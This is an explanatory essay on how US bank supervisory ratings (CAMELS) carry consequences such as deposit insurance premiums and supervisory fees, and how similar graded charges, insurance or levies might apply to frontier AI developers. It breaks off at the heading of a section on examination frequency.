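# Consequences attached to bank supervisory ratings and their possible analogues for AI developers

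## How bank supervisors grade banks and what a grade is for

Bank examiners in the United States grade every bank, savings association and credit union they supervise on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The grade is called a CAMELS rating, after the six things examiners assess: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The grade on its own is only an opinion, but over several decades Congress and the regulators have attached many consequences to it. A bank with a poor grade now pays more for its deposit insurance, is examined more often and needs permission for things that a well-graded bank can do without it. A rating-contingent consequence is any cost, restriction or privilege that depends on such a grade.

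The arrangement is one possible model for overseeing the companies that build the most capable AI systems. No authority is known to grade those companies and attach legal effects to the grades, so every AI counterpart to a bank rule is currently a proposal.

### Who examines banks, and what they look at

Which agency examines a bank depends on the bank's charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and federal savings associations, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). According to its *Supervisory Developments*, the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) and state member banks (state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits, supervises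 state-chartered banks outside the system, and the National Credit Union Administration supervises credit unions. State regulators also conduct examinations. Together the federal agencies supervise more than 8,500 institutions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

All of them use one scale, which comes from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which includes these agencies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the state regulators. Congress created the council in 1978 after a run of bank failures. Critics at the time complained that regulators found it hard to coordinate because each had its own way of deciding which banks needed special attention, according to *Why Do Supervisors Rate Banking Organizations?* (2021), by Federal Reserve officials James Bergin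 and Kevin Stiroh. The council adopted the scale in 1979 with five components and added the sixth, sensitivity to market risk, in 1996.

Five of the components are close to what an outside analyst would study. Capital is the cushion that absorbs losses. Asset quality reflects how likely the bank's loans and investments are to go bad. Earnings reflect how well profits support the business, and liquidity reflects whether the bank can meet its payments as they fall due. Sensitivity to market risk reflects how much a change in interest rates, exchange rates or prices could hurt the bank. The management component is a different kind of measure, a judgment of how well the board and executives identify and control risk. It draws on internal audits, reporting systems, compliance with the law and whether one person dominates the bank.

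Examiners can make that judgment because they have access to all of a bank's records and employees during an examination. The FDIC requires this access in *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025), the part of its manual that covers grading. Near the end of the examination, the examiner in charge discusses the proposed grades with senior management, and a regional director approves or changes them.

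Examiners set the composite rating, the single overall grade, by judgment rather than by averaging the six component ratings, and they may give some components more weight than others. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from observable facts about banks and found that it explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings. Ratings differed more from the benchmark where examiners had more private information, as one would hope, since examiners are sent in large part to find things that the accounts do not show. But the researchers also found that some examiners were persistently stricter than others, and that access to information did not explain the difference.

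### What each grade means

The FDIC's manual contains the composite definitions that date from 1996. They run as follows, in condensed form.

| Composite rating | Condition of the bank | Worst component normally allowed | Failure | Supervisory response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect, with minor weaknesses at most | 2 | Not mentioned; these banks withstand shocks best | No cause for concern |
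| 2 | Fundamentally sound, with moderate weaknesses that the board and executives are able and willing to correct | 3 | Not mentioned; the bank is stable | Informal and limited |
| 3 | Weaknesses from moderate to severe; management may lack the ability or the will to fix them in time | 4 | Unlikely | More than normal supervision, possibly with enforcement action |
| 4 | Unsafe and unsound practices or conditions that management is not resolving | No stated limit | A distinct possibility | Close attention and, in most cases, formal enforcement action |
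| 5 | Critically deficient, with problems beyond management's ability or willingness to correct | No stated limit | Highly probable | Ongoing attention; the bank needs outside help at once |

Enforcement action can be informal, such as a private memorandum of understanding between the bank and its regulator, or formal, such as a public cease and desist order.

Most of the legal consequences come from two downgrades, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4. Any rating worse than 2 counts as less than satisfactory, and a bank needs a 2 or better on both the composite and the management component to be "well managed", a status that allows certain acquisitions and activities. A downgrade from 3 to 4 normally puts a bank in "troubled condition", which brings controls on its executives and their pay. A one-grade downgrade can therefore have serious consequences even when supervisors still consider failure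 unlikely.

There is some evidence that the grades track the risk of bank failure. In its May 2026 Federal Register proposal to revise the scale, the FFIEC cited a 2025 study by Correia and colleagues, which found supervisory ratings more informative about bank failure than balance sheet figures alone. That finding applies to the scale as examiners have used it so far, with considerable weight on management.

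### Who learns the grade

The bank's directors and senior executives learn both the composite and the component grades, but the public does not. Except in very limited circumstances, a bank may not disclose its grade without written consent from its main federal regulator.

Bergin and Stiroh give the usual reasons for secrecy. Supervisors have full access to a bank's information and must form subjective opinions about it, and their findings can include the bank's commercial plans. Publishing a weakness can also make it worse. Depositors may leave if they read that a bank has trouble funding itself, and criminals may target the bank if they read that its computer security is poor. The public gets only aggregate information on ratings, such as that in the Federal Reserve's twice-yearly supervision report.

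Some scholars think this is the wrong balance. *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) argues that more timely disclosure would expose failures by supervisors, who can now grade a bank too leniently without outsiders knowing. Congress does require publication of ratings under the Community Reinvestment Act, which assess how well a bank serves the credit needs of its local area. Those ratings carry little risk of starting a run, which probably explains much of the difference.

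A bank's grade is confidential, but some of its consequences are visible, so an outsider may see a healthy-looking bank decline to expand for no apparent reason.

### Three ways a grade acts on a bank

In 1979, regulators originally wanted the scale to help them find the banks that needed attention and send examiners there. Most of the consequences attached to ratings came later. In 1990, the Federal Reserve required banks in troubled condition to give notice before changing directors or senior executives. In 1991, Congress limited central bank lending to banks with a composite rating of 5. Statutes of 1996, 1999 and 2010 then made a growing number of activities depend on well managed status. Bergin and Stiroh doubt that anyone has since reviewed all these consequences together to see what incentives they create.

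The four kinds of consequences are what a bank pays, how often examiners inspect it, what it needs permission to do, and how fast it may grow. Bergin and Stiroh distinguish three channels through which any of these might change a bank's conduct, and the FFIEC adopts the same three in its Federal Register notice.

The simplest purpose of a grade is communication. An examination of a large bank produces findings on many subjects, from loan files to money-laundering filters, and the board can see from a single number how worried the supervisors are. Boards act on this, sometimes by replacing executives. A grade can do this without a penalty attached, though directors would presumably take a bad grade less seriously if they knew it had no consequences.

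A supervisor can also respond to a poor grade by restricting the risky activity directly. If a bank receives a poor grade for treating its customers badly, the supervisor may stop it from opening new branches, so that fewer customers are exposed to the problem. This restriction helps even if the bank never improves. But the supervisor has to identify which activity causes the danger, tie the restriction to that activity, and know when the bank has fixed the fault.

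The third channel is incentive. A poor grade triggers restrictions that need not relate to the fault, and the bank fixes the fault to get them lifted. A financial holding company (a bank's parent with permission to enter other financial businesses) that ceases to be well managed must sign an agreement with the Federal Reserve and loses the freedom to make certain new investments, even ones it would have handled well or that would have made it safer. This approach appeals to a designer because the most painful restriction can be used for every kind of fault. Bergin and Stiroh give the example of a limit on dividends. If banks hate that limit most, a regulator could use it against poor compliance as readily as against thin capital. If penalties are too uneven, a bank may concentrate on the faults that carry the heaviest ones and neglect the rest.

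Unlike direct restriction, the incentive channel fails to protect the people at risk if the regulator overestimates how much the bank minds the penalty, because the bank then carries on as before. It also depends more on the grade being current. A broad penalty based on a stale examination punishes a bank for a fault it may have already fixed, so Bergin and Stiroh conclude that supervisors who use broad penalties should keep examinations up to date and lift the penalties promptly once they verify the repair. They leave open whether consequences should follow automatically from a grade or be left to the supervisor's discretion. Automatic consequences are predictable, while discretion lets supervisors correct for a grade that fits the firm badly, with some loss of transparency and perceived fairness.

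One measure often works through more than one channel. When FDIC examiners expect to downgrade a bank to a composite 3 or worse, a supervisor gives its chief executive a letter by the end of the examination. The letter conveys the tentative downgrade and warns against expanding the balance sheet or taking on more risk. It also requires the bank to obtain the regional director's non-objection before any transaction that would materially change its balance sheet. The letter combines communication with direct restriction, and it takes effect before the grade is final.

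Two insiders proposed the three channels as a framework, which nobody has tested. Researchers have shown that the grades as a whole change behaviour. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that banks graded more harshly than the benchmark predicted later grew and lent less and held more capital, while banks graded more leniently tended to take more risk later. These findings don't show which channel was responsible, because a bank that shrinks after a harsh grade may have accepted the criticism or may have been barred from growing.

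### The revision of 2026

On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026) announced the first comprehensive revision of the scale in 30 years. The revision keeps the six components and five grades but changes the evidence an examiner needs before giving a bad grade. The management component changes most.

The announcement confirms the direction of the May proposal, which was to focus the grades on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risk profile. It does not include the new definitions, so the wording below comes from the proposal. Anyone drafting a scheme on the new model should check that wording against the final notice.

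Under the 1996 text, examiners give the management component "special consideration" when they set the composite. The proposal deletes that instruction. The agencies' own analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 suggested that management had been the most influential component, particularly in recent years. The proposal also cuts the list of factors behind the management grade from twelve to eight. The four dropped factors are the depth of the management team and its succession plans, responsiveness to auditors and supervisors, willingness to serve the community's banking needs, and the bank's overall performance, which other grades already cover.

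The more important change is a new threshold. Examiners can currently give management a 3 because risk controls are less than satisfactory for the bank's type of business. Under the proposed text, the weakness would generally have to result in "material financial risk to the institution", with exceptions for unreliable financial reporting, failure to safeguard assets and significant breaches of law. Findings from specialist reviews, in areas such as money laundering or information systems, would count only if they affected the bank's overall condition, posed material financial risk or amounted to significant noncompliance.

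The composite definitions move the same way:

- **Grade 3** would require less than satisfactory financial performance, or inadequate risk management that results in material financial risk. Significant breaches of law could also justify it. The 1996 text allows a 3 where management merely seems unable or unwilling to deal with weaknesses in time.
- **Grade 4** would require "deficient" financial performance. The 1996 text speaks of serious financial *or managerial* deficiencies.
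- **Grade 5** would require "critically deficient" financial performance, and the reference to inadequate risk management goes.

In *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026), the law firm Debevoise compares the two texts and expects fewer downgrades unrelated to financial risk. It also notes that the proposal never defines "material financial risk". Campbell (2026) reported in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* that banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected to this omission.

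The FFIEC can only recommend the revision, and each agency has to adopt it for itself. The council's announcement does not list any agency that has done so. The OCC has said it will issue its own proposal shortly and that its examiners will keep using the existing version until it adopts changes. The definitions in the table above therefore still apply to national banks.

### The AI side

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts give leading developers letter grades for their safety practices. Unlike a CAMELS rating, the index is public and has no legal effect, so a developer with a poor grade pays no higher fee and needs no extra permission. Its reviewers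 also lack a bank examiner's right to inspect files. Of the three channels, the index has only communication, though embarrassment over a poor grade may strengthen its effect.

For a grade to have legal force, AI companies would have to be under legal supervision, not only their models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Many proposed rules apply to a model once its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, passes a threshold. Their rules would apply instead to companies with certain characteristics, such as very high spending on AI research and development. They argue that training compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, and that much of the risk comes from how a company conducts itself, including how it guards its technology and uses models internally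 before release. Peter Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), looks to bank-style supervision, in which officials have access to information inside the firm and discretion over how to respond to it.

Bergin and Stiroh observe that a bank can obey every statute and regulation and still run itself unsafely, so rules alone are not enough. The same is plausibly true of AI developers, whose technology changes faster than any rulebook. But the usual justification for such intrusive oversight of banks is that they have a public safety net, above all deposit insurance. AI developers have no equivalent, so the argument for supervising them would have to rest on the harm they might do to others.

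A grade would also be harder to assign to an AI developer than to a bank. Five of the six CAMELS components concern a bank's finances, which can be measured with figures. A grade for an AI developer's safety would probably be more like the management component alone, whose influence the FFIEC has just set out to reduce. A drafter who wanted to follow the revised bank scale would also need a counterpart to "material financial risk" that specifies how much danger to the public a weakness must create before it can lower the developer's grade.

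## Charging poorly graded firms more, through insurance premiums and fees

Every insured bank pays the FDIC a quarterly premium for deposit insurance, and a bank with a poor CAMELS rating usually pays more. Of all the consequences attached to a rating, this is the closest to a simple price, because the premium itself doesn't restrict what the bank can do.

A bank's deposit insurance premium is its assessment base multiplied by its assessment rate. The base is the bank's average total assets minus its average tangible equity, or roughly what it owes to others. The rate is expressed in basis points (hundredths of one percent) per year, and the FDIC recalculates it every quarter from the bank's accounts and grades. Mitchell (2022) submitted the current rates to the FDIC's board in *Final Rule on Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates*, and they took effect in January 2023.

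### The formula for small banks

The FDIC treats a bank as small if it has less than $10 billion in assets, and as established once it has had insurance for five years. For these banks, the regulation on FDIC's *Assessment pricing methods* prescribes four steps:

1. The FDIC takes seven ratios from the bank's quarterly report. They cover capital, pre-tax income, nonperforming loans, foreclosed property, brokered deposits (deposits that a middleman gathers), asset growth over the past year, and the mix of loans. For the last of these, it multiplies each type of loan's share of assets by the rate at which banks have historically written off such loans.
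2. It averages the six component grades, with weights of 25 percent each for capital and management, 20 percent for asset quality, and 10 percent each for earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.
3. It multiplies each ratio, and the average grade, by a fixed pricing multiplier and adds everything to a "uniform amount" that is the same for all banks. That amount was 7.352 basis points before the FDIC raised all rates by two points in 2023.
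4. It checks the result against a minimum and a maximum that depend on the composite rating. A result outside those limits moves to the nearer one.

In symbols, the first three steps give

R = U + m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + … + m₇x₇ + m₈C

where U is the uniform amount, the x's are the seven ratios, C is the average component grade and the m's are the multipliers. The bank pays R if R lies within the limits for its composite rating.

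The grades therefore affect the premium both through a weighted average of the component ratings and through the composite rating, which sets the premium's limits. A bank with a 2 on every component has an average of 2.00, and if examiners downgrade only its management component to a 3, the average rises to 2.25. A 3 for capital would have the same effect, so the formula gives a judgment about managers as much weight as a judgment about the bank's cushion against losses.

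The FDIC's *Assessments* (2016) bases insurance premiums on a statistical model of the chance that a bank fails within three years. The FDIC (2016) told its board that under the older system, banks outside the best risk category paid one of three flat rates that depended only on composite rating and capital.

The current limits, in basis points per year, are these:

| | Small bank, composite 1 or 2 | Small bank, composite 3 | Small bank, composite 4 or 5 | Large bank, any composite |
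|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial rate | 5 to 18 | 8 to 32 | 18 to 32 | 5 to 32 |
| Rate after adjustments | 2.5 to 18 | 4 to 32 | 13 to 32 | 2.5 to 42 |

The adjustments are mostly discounts for banks with long-term unsecured debt, whose holders lose money before the insurance fund does. Large banks that rely on brokered deposits can pay up to 10 points extra.

A small bank graded 1 or 2 pays an initial rate of at most 18 points, however weak its ratios. One graded 3 pays at least 8 points, and one graded 4 or 5 pays at least 18.

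### What a downgrade costs

On an assessment base of $1 billion, one basis point costs $100,000 a year. The table below gives the annual premium, before adjustments, for three hypothetical banks of that size. The banks differ only in the rate the formula produces before the limits apply. For simplicity, the table holds that rate constant as the composite rating worsens, although in practice worse component grades would raise it somewhat.

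| Formula result | Composite 2 | Composite 3 | Composite 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 basis points (strong accounts) | $500,000 | $800,000 | $1,800,000 |
| 12 basis points (middling accounts) | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,800,000 |
| 25 basis points (weak accounts) | $1,800,000 | $2,500,000 | $2,500,000 |

The bank with strong accounts pays $300,000 more after a downgrade from 2 to 3, and another $1 million after a downgrade to 4. The bank with weak accounts pays $700,000 more after the first downgrade, which removes the ceiling, and nothing more after the second. The middling bank pays almost the same after a downgrade to 3. Because the cost of a downgrade depends on the bank's accounts, a drafter who copied the bands would need to work out which firms each boundary affects. The jumps in premium also give a bank near a boundary a reason to dispute its grade.

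These sums are noticeable but not crippling. Mitchell's staff estimated that a rise of two basis points would reduce a small bank's income by 1.0 percent on average. At that ratio, downgrading the strong bank from a 2 to a 4, which raises its rate by 13 basis points, would cost it about 6.5 percent of its income. The new rate applies from the day the grade changes, even mid-quarter.

The top rate is probably too low for the worst banks. Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing in the coming year, and its failure would cost the fund 20 percent of the assessment base. The expected loss is then 1 percent of the base, or 100 basis points, about three times the maximum initial rate. The law requires the FDIC to consider how its charges affect banks' capital and earnings as well as the fund's likely losses, which may explain part of the gap. A fully risk-based premium would also charge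 the most to banks that were already short of money.

It is hard to establish whether the premium makes banks behave more safely, because the cuts in lending that Beyhaghi and colleagues found could also come from the other consequences of a harsh grade.

### The scorecard for large banks

For banks with $10 billion or more in assets, the FDIC uses a scorecard on which a higher score means more risk. It first calculates a performance score from three parts:

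- the average component grade, which counts for 30 percent
- the bank's ability to withstand losses on its assets, which counts for 50 percent
- its ability to withstand a loss of funding, which counts for 20 percent.

An average grade of 1 gives a CAMELS score of 25, and an average of 3.5 or worse gives 100. Because the CAMELS score has a weight of 30 percent, the 75-point difference between the best and worst grades changes the performance score by 22.5 points.

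The FDIC then multiplies the performance score by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 that reflects how much the fund would lose if the bank failed. The total score ranges from 30, at which the bank pays 5 basis points, to 90, at which it pays 32, and the rate rises faster towards the top. After the multiplication, the grades can move the total by at most 27 points of the 60-point range, so even the worst grades can't take a large bank from the lowest rate to the highest without bad figures on other measures.

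A large bank with a composite rating of 4 faces no separate floor. The FDIC may, however, move a large bank's total score up or down by as much as 15 points, a quarter of the whole range, for significant risks that the scorecard misses. Before raising the score, it generally has to tell the bank and its main regulator why and give both a chance to respond. On an assessment base of $100 billion, each basis point in the premium rate costs a bank $10 million a year.

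Frontier AI developers would resemble these banks in size, but the scorecard requires good figures for the 70 percent of the score that doesn't come from the supervisory grade, and a supervisor of AI developers might have little besides the grade.

### The proposed rate cut of June 2026

On 25 June 2026 the FDIC's three board members voted unanimously to propose lower rates, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC proposes to adjust assessment methodologies, rate schedules* (2026). The insurance fund had recovered to 1.43 percent of insured deposits by the first quarter, above the legal minimum of 1.35 percent, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026). The comment period closed on 31 August. The FDIC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December, so the rates in the table above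 still apply.

Under the proposal, small banks would pay two basis points less. Summers, a risk specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, says rates would then range from 3 to 30 points and estimates that established community banks' total annual premiums would fall from $1.6 billion to $1.1 billion. If the FDIC lowers both ends of every band by two points, the bands would become 3 to 16, 6 to 30 and 16 to 30. Every premium in the $1 billion example would then fall by $200,000, but the amount added by each downgrade would stay the same.

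It would matter more to 76 mid-sized banks. The proposal raises the boundary between small and large banks from $10 billion to $30 billion, which would move these banks from the scorecard to the formula. Most would pay less. But the formula, unlike the scorecard, sets minimum rates for banks with poor composite ratings, so a bank with strong accounts and a composite rating of 4 could pay more. The 76 banks could choose to keep the scorecard for eight quarters.

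Large banks would get a reduction of one basis point, and could earn up to one more by preparing for their own failure. A bank would get half a point for showing that it can fill an online data room for potential buyers within 48 hours. It would get no partial credit, and would have to repeat the test every three years. It would get the other half point for agreeing to give the FDIC temporary access to its deposit, loan and accounting data. On an assessment base of $100 billion, each half point is worth $5 million a year. Unlike the rest of the premium, the additional discount requires no grading, because it depends only on whether the bank has taken each step.

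### The Comptroller's surcharge

National banks and federal savings associations also pay for their own supervision. The OCC covers its costs with a fee it collects twice a year, based mainly on a bank's assets. Under the OCC's *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure*, a bank with a composite rating of 3 pays a surcharge of 50 percent, and a bank with a 4 or 5 pays 100 percent. A bank whose ordinary fee is $200,000 a year would pay $300,000 with a 3 and $400,000 with a 4. For the largest banks, the surcharge applies only to the part of the fee that comes from the first $250 billion of assets.

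Poorly graded banks pay a surcharge because they take up more of the supervisors' time. When the OCC raised the surcharge in 2001, it said it wanted to allocate the expense of supervising troubled institutions more equitably. To set the surcharge, the OCC therefore needs only a rough estimate of what supervision costs, and does not need to know how likely a bank is to fail.

This charge responds more slowly to a change in grade than the insurance premium does. The OCC uses the grade on 31 December or 30 June, so a later change has no effect until the next half-year. Because the surcharge is a percentage of the underlying fee, its dollar amount will also fall by a quarter when the OCC cuts its main fee rates by 25 percent from January 2027.

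From 2027 the OCC will apply the same surcharges to issuers of payment stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency. An issuer in "less than satisfactory" condition will pay 50 percent extra, and one in "deficient" or "critically deficient" condition will pay 100 percent extra. Regulators can therefore extend graded fees to a new kind of technology firm soon after a legislature brings it under supervision.

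### Why the FDIC can price risk, and whether an AI authority could

The FDIC sets the premiums and its fund pays when a bank fails, so it bears the loss and can measure in dollars how far off its pricing was. The losses are usually small relative to the fund. Mitchell reports that about four banks a year failed between 2016 and 2021, at an average annual cost of $208 million, and that the fund held more than $120 billion by mid-2022. If premiums prove too low, the FDIC can collect more afterwards. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, it recovered its extraordinary costs through a special assessment on banks over eight quarters.

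No such fund pays when an AI model causes harm. The victims bear the loss unless a court makes the developer pay, and the developer can pay only what it owns plus what its insurers owe it. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when the damage it could do exceeds what it could pay. Such a firm has too little financial reason to prevent its largest possible accidents, because bankruptcy limits its own loss. A legislature could set up a fund, but it would have to define the losses covered, which is harder for AI than for a bank failure, where there is a closing date and a list of depositors. After a cyberattack carried out with the help of a model, the attacker, the victim's security staff and the company that deployed the model might all share the blame with the developer.

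The FDIC also has many banks to learn from. *Fifth bank fails in 2026 as drip of small-bank closures continues* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that five banks had failed in 2026 by late August, the most since 2023. The fifth, Tioga-Franklin Savings Bank, should cost the deposit insurance fund $5.5 million. EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized Losses* reports 4,205 insured institutions in the third quarter, 39 of them on the FDIC's list of problem banks.

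Even so, when the FDIC built an earlier pricing model in 2006, so few banks had failed since the early 1990s that it did not try to estimate the probability of failure (FDIC 2016). As a proxy, it estimated the chance that a bank with a composite rating of 1 or 2 would fall to a 3 or worse within a year. It began modeling failure directly only after the 2008 financial crisis had produced hundreds more failures.

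An authority setting premiums for AI developers would have far less data to work with. If there were ten frontier developers and they had disasters at the rate of five per 4,205 firms a year, the authority would see one about every 80 years. The true rate could be much higher, but no one could estimate it from such a short record, and the technology would have changed many times between disasters. Small losses, such as those from bad advice or defamation, are common enough to price, but they would probably be little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

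An AI authority could use a proxy, as the FDIC did in 2006, and base its charges on the chance of a lesser event, such as a serious security breach or a failed safety test. The FDIC could trust its proxy because the bank failures of the 1980s and early 1990s had shown supervisors how banks deteriorate. Without a similar record, an AI authority that based charges on the chance of a bad grade would only be counting its own opinion twice.

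Compulsory participation is the easiest of these conditions to reproduce. If deposit insurance were voluntary, the safest banks would be tempted to leave, premiums for the rest would rise, and more would leave, although few banks could attract ordinary depositors without it. A legislature could similarly require any developer selling AI services in its market, including foreign developers, to buy insurance or pay a levy. But in return for their premiums, banks get depositors who do not run at the first rumour of trouble. An AI developer would get nothing comparable unless the scheme also limited its liability, so it would have more reason to resist the scheme or to train and use models elsewhere.

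### Compulsory liability cover

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability, under which courts would make AI developers pay for certain harms even if they had taken reasonable care. Because strict liability alone would not cover disasters too large for anyone to pay for, he also proposes punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could have led to such a disaster, and compulsory insurance so that the damages can be paid.

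As a simplified example, suppose that releasing a model with a certain flaw carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million. The flaw also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a minor accident, after which a court can hold the developer liable. To make the developer face the full $100 million in advance, the court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages after the minor accident, since a 1 in 100 chance of paying $10 billion is an expected payment of $100 million.

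Under such a scheme, the legislature sets the minimum cover, courts determine what insurers may have to pay, and insurers set the premium. The premium could be large enough to matter. If the law required $10 billion of cover and insurers charged 2 percent, the premium would be $200 million a year, and an insurer worried about large losses might charge several times that. The law could tie the minimum cover to the grade, for instance by doubling it for a developer graded 4.

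The difficulty is that a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and each insurer would have to predict how courts will use such estimates. If experts thought the disaster ten times less likely, the damages in the example would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. Some US states also restrict insurance for punitive damages, so a statute would have to override those rules.

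Insurers might refuse to cover a model. Weil answers that a developer should not deploy a model if no insurer will cover it at an affordable price. That is consistent, but it turns a price into a ban and leaves the decision to insurers, who may refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a shortage of capital. A legislature that wants to ban dangerous models would do better to ban them explicitly and let a public authority apply the ban.

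Private insurers would also have trouble using a bank-style grade. The FDIC sees CAMELS ratings because it is both an insurer and a supervisor, but private companies are not allowed to see them. If grades for AI developers were equally secret, the law would have to make an exception for insurers and penalize leaks.

### A state indemnity scheme

Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government indemnify AI developers against losses that no private insurer could cover, and charge every developer a fee based on its risk. Of the AI proposals, this is the most similar to deposit insurance, because the same public body would collect the fees and bear the losses. After the most extreme disasters there might be nobody left to compensate, so for those risks the indemnity would mean little and the fee would act as a tax on risk.

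To make up for the lack of loss data, Trout proposes that the government survey experts, including the developers' own staff, on how likely each developer is to cause a catastrophe. Because developers know the most about their own risks but also have the strongest motive to understate them, Trout uses a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they earn more when their answer is more common than the group predicted. Under certain assumptions, answering honestly is then each respondent's best strategy, even though nobody can check the answers against the facts.

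Those assumptions would be harder to meet for AI. The method works best with many respondents who answer independently, but few people understand frontier models, and they know one another and often own shares in the companies concerned. A company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake could also pay its staff far more for answers that help it than the survey pays for honest ones.

The size of the fee would depend almost entirely on the experts' survey answers. If they put the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, the fair fee is $1 billion. If they put it at 1 in 100,000, the fee is $10 million. A $1 billion fee would matter to any developer, but the largest could ignore one of $10 million. By comparison, the highest initial rate for deposit insurance is only 6.4 times the lowest. A legislature could set similar limits for AI, with a minimum fee for each grade,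 so that a surprising survey result could not multiply a developer's bill by a hundred. The fee would then depend more on the limits the legislature chose than on the survey.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research, partly by matching what developers contribute to projects of their choice. Developers would get something in return, but spending the fees immediately wouldn't build up a reserve, so the Treasury would have to pay for a disaster from general taxation.

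In a companion paper, Trout uses nuclear power as a model. The US Price-Anderson Act requires reactor operators to buy private insurance, and if an accident exceeds that coverage, they must all contribute more than $150 million per reactor. The FDIC's 2023 special assessment worked similarly. Charging firms after a loss avoids the need to forecast it and gives each firm a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But because there are only a few AI developers, each would owe a large share, and an accident that destroyed confidence in AI could leave the others unable to pay.

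### What private insurers cover

Insurers already sell some AI cover, but ordinary business policies have been moving towards excluding AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers have been able to use them since January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion then.

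Specialist firms fill part of the gap. Armilla arranges cover through the Lloyd's of London market for AI products that perform badly, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with audits against its own safety standard. Its audit is somewhat like a bank examination conducted by a private firm. These policies mostly suit businesses that use AI models or build products on them. Such businesses have relatively small claims.

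Frontier developers need far more cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources gave a much lower figure. That same year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times the higher figure, to settle a single copyright case brought by authors. Insurers also rely on most of their customers not having large losses in the same year, and a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

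In this market, each insurer sets its own price based on a few years of small claims and its engineers' assessment of the customer. A developer that dislikes the price can go without insurance, unless its customers insist on it. The exclusions could make customers more likely to insist, since a hospital with no cover for AI errors has good reason to demand that the developer promise to pay for them. For now, voluntary insurance is too small to discipline the largest developers, and the designer of a rating system should not expect premiums to substitute for a grade.

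### A levy scaled by grade

A supervisory levy on the OCC's model would not require loss data. The supervisor would set the charge using records of its own costs, which it could collect from the first examination. Developers with poor grades would pay more because they take up more of the examiners' time. The supervisor could explain the charge to a court without claiming to know the probability of a catastrophe.

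But a charge that only recovers costs would be too small to change how a frontier developer behaves. Suppose a developer pays $20 million a year to cover the cost of its supervision, and the fee doubles when its grade falls to a 4. If the company has revenue of $20 billion, the extra $20 million is 0.1% of that. The money would help by paying for more inspectors, but the company would be unlikely to delay a profitable model to avoid the charge.

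To create an incentive, the levy would have to depend on the developer's size, as the FDIC's premium does. The FDIC can use a bank's debts, which are a fair guide to how much the fund could lose, but AI has no equivalent measure. Revenue is easy to audit, but a levy based on it would penalise a popular, harmless product and miss a dangerous model that the company uses only internally. Training compute has the weaknesses that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. Their alternative, spending on AI research and development, is probably the least bad choice because it includes internal work and is hard to hide, though accountants would disagree about which spending counts.

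Basing charges on net profit would be a mistake. Under its Digital Services Act, the European Union charges very large online platforms a supervisory fee capped at 0.05 percent of worldwide annual net income, so a platform that reports a loss pays nothing. Several AI developers have made heavy losses for years while growing.

A developer that spends $10 billion on research would owe only $13 million under a levy of 13 basis points. That is the difference between the rates for a strong small bank graded 2 and one graded 4. At 2 percent, the developer would owe $200 million, but the drafter would have to choose a rate that high for its deterrent effect, and could not defend it as the cost of supervision or as an estimate of expected loss. In many legal systems, that would make the charge a tax or a penalty, which the legislature would have to authorise expressly.

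A large levy could also do harm by taking money from a developer just when it needs to repair its security or hire safety staff. The FDIC has a similar concern about banks, and raised its rates in 2023 partly to avoid raising them when banks were weak. An AI authority could hold the extra charge in a separate account and return part of it once examiners had verified the repair.

A more modest approach, based on the FDIC's proposed discounts for large banks, would need neither loss data nor a reliable grade. The authority could charge every developer a substantial flat levy and take a fixed amount off for each safety measure that an examiner can check. A developer might get one discount for shutting down a deployed model within a set time during an unannounced drill, and another for giving supervisors continuous access to its security logs. Developers would probably choose the cheapest measures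 first, so the authority should offer discounts only for measures it is willing to let some developers skip.

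## Inspecting poorly graded firms more often

A premium or discount that depends on a grade is only as accurate as the last examination. US law therefore limits the time between bank examinations, and for smaller banks the limit depends partly on the grade.

### The 12-month rule

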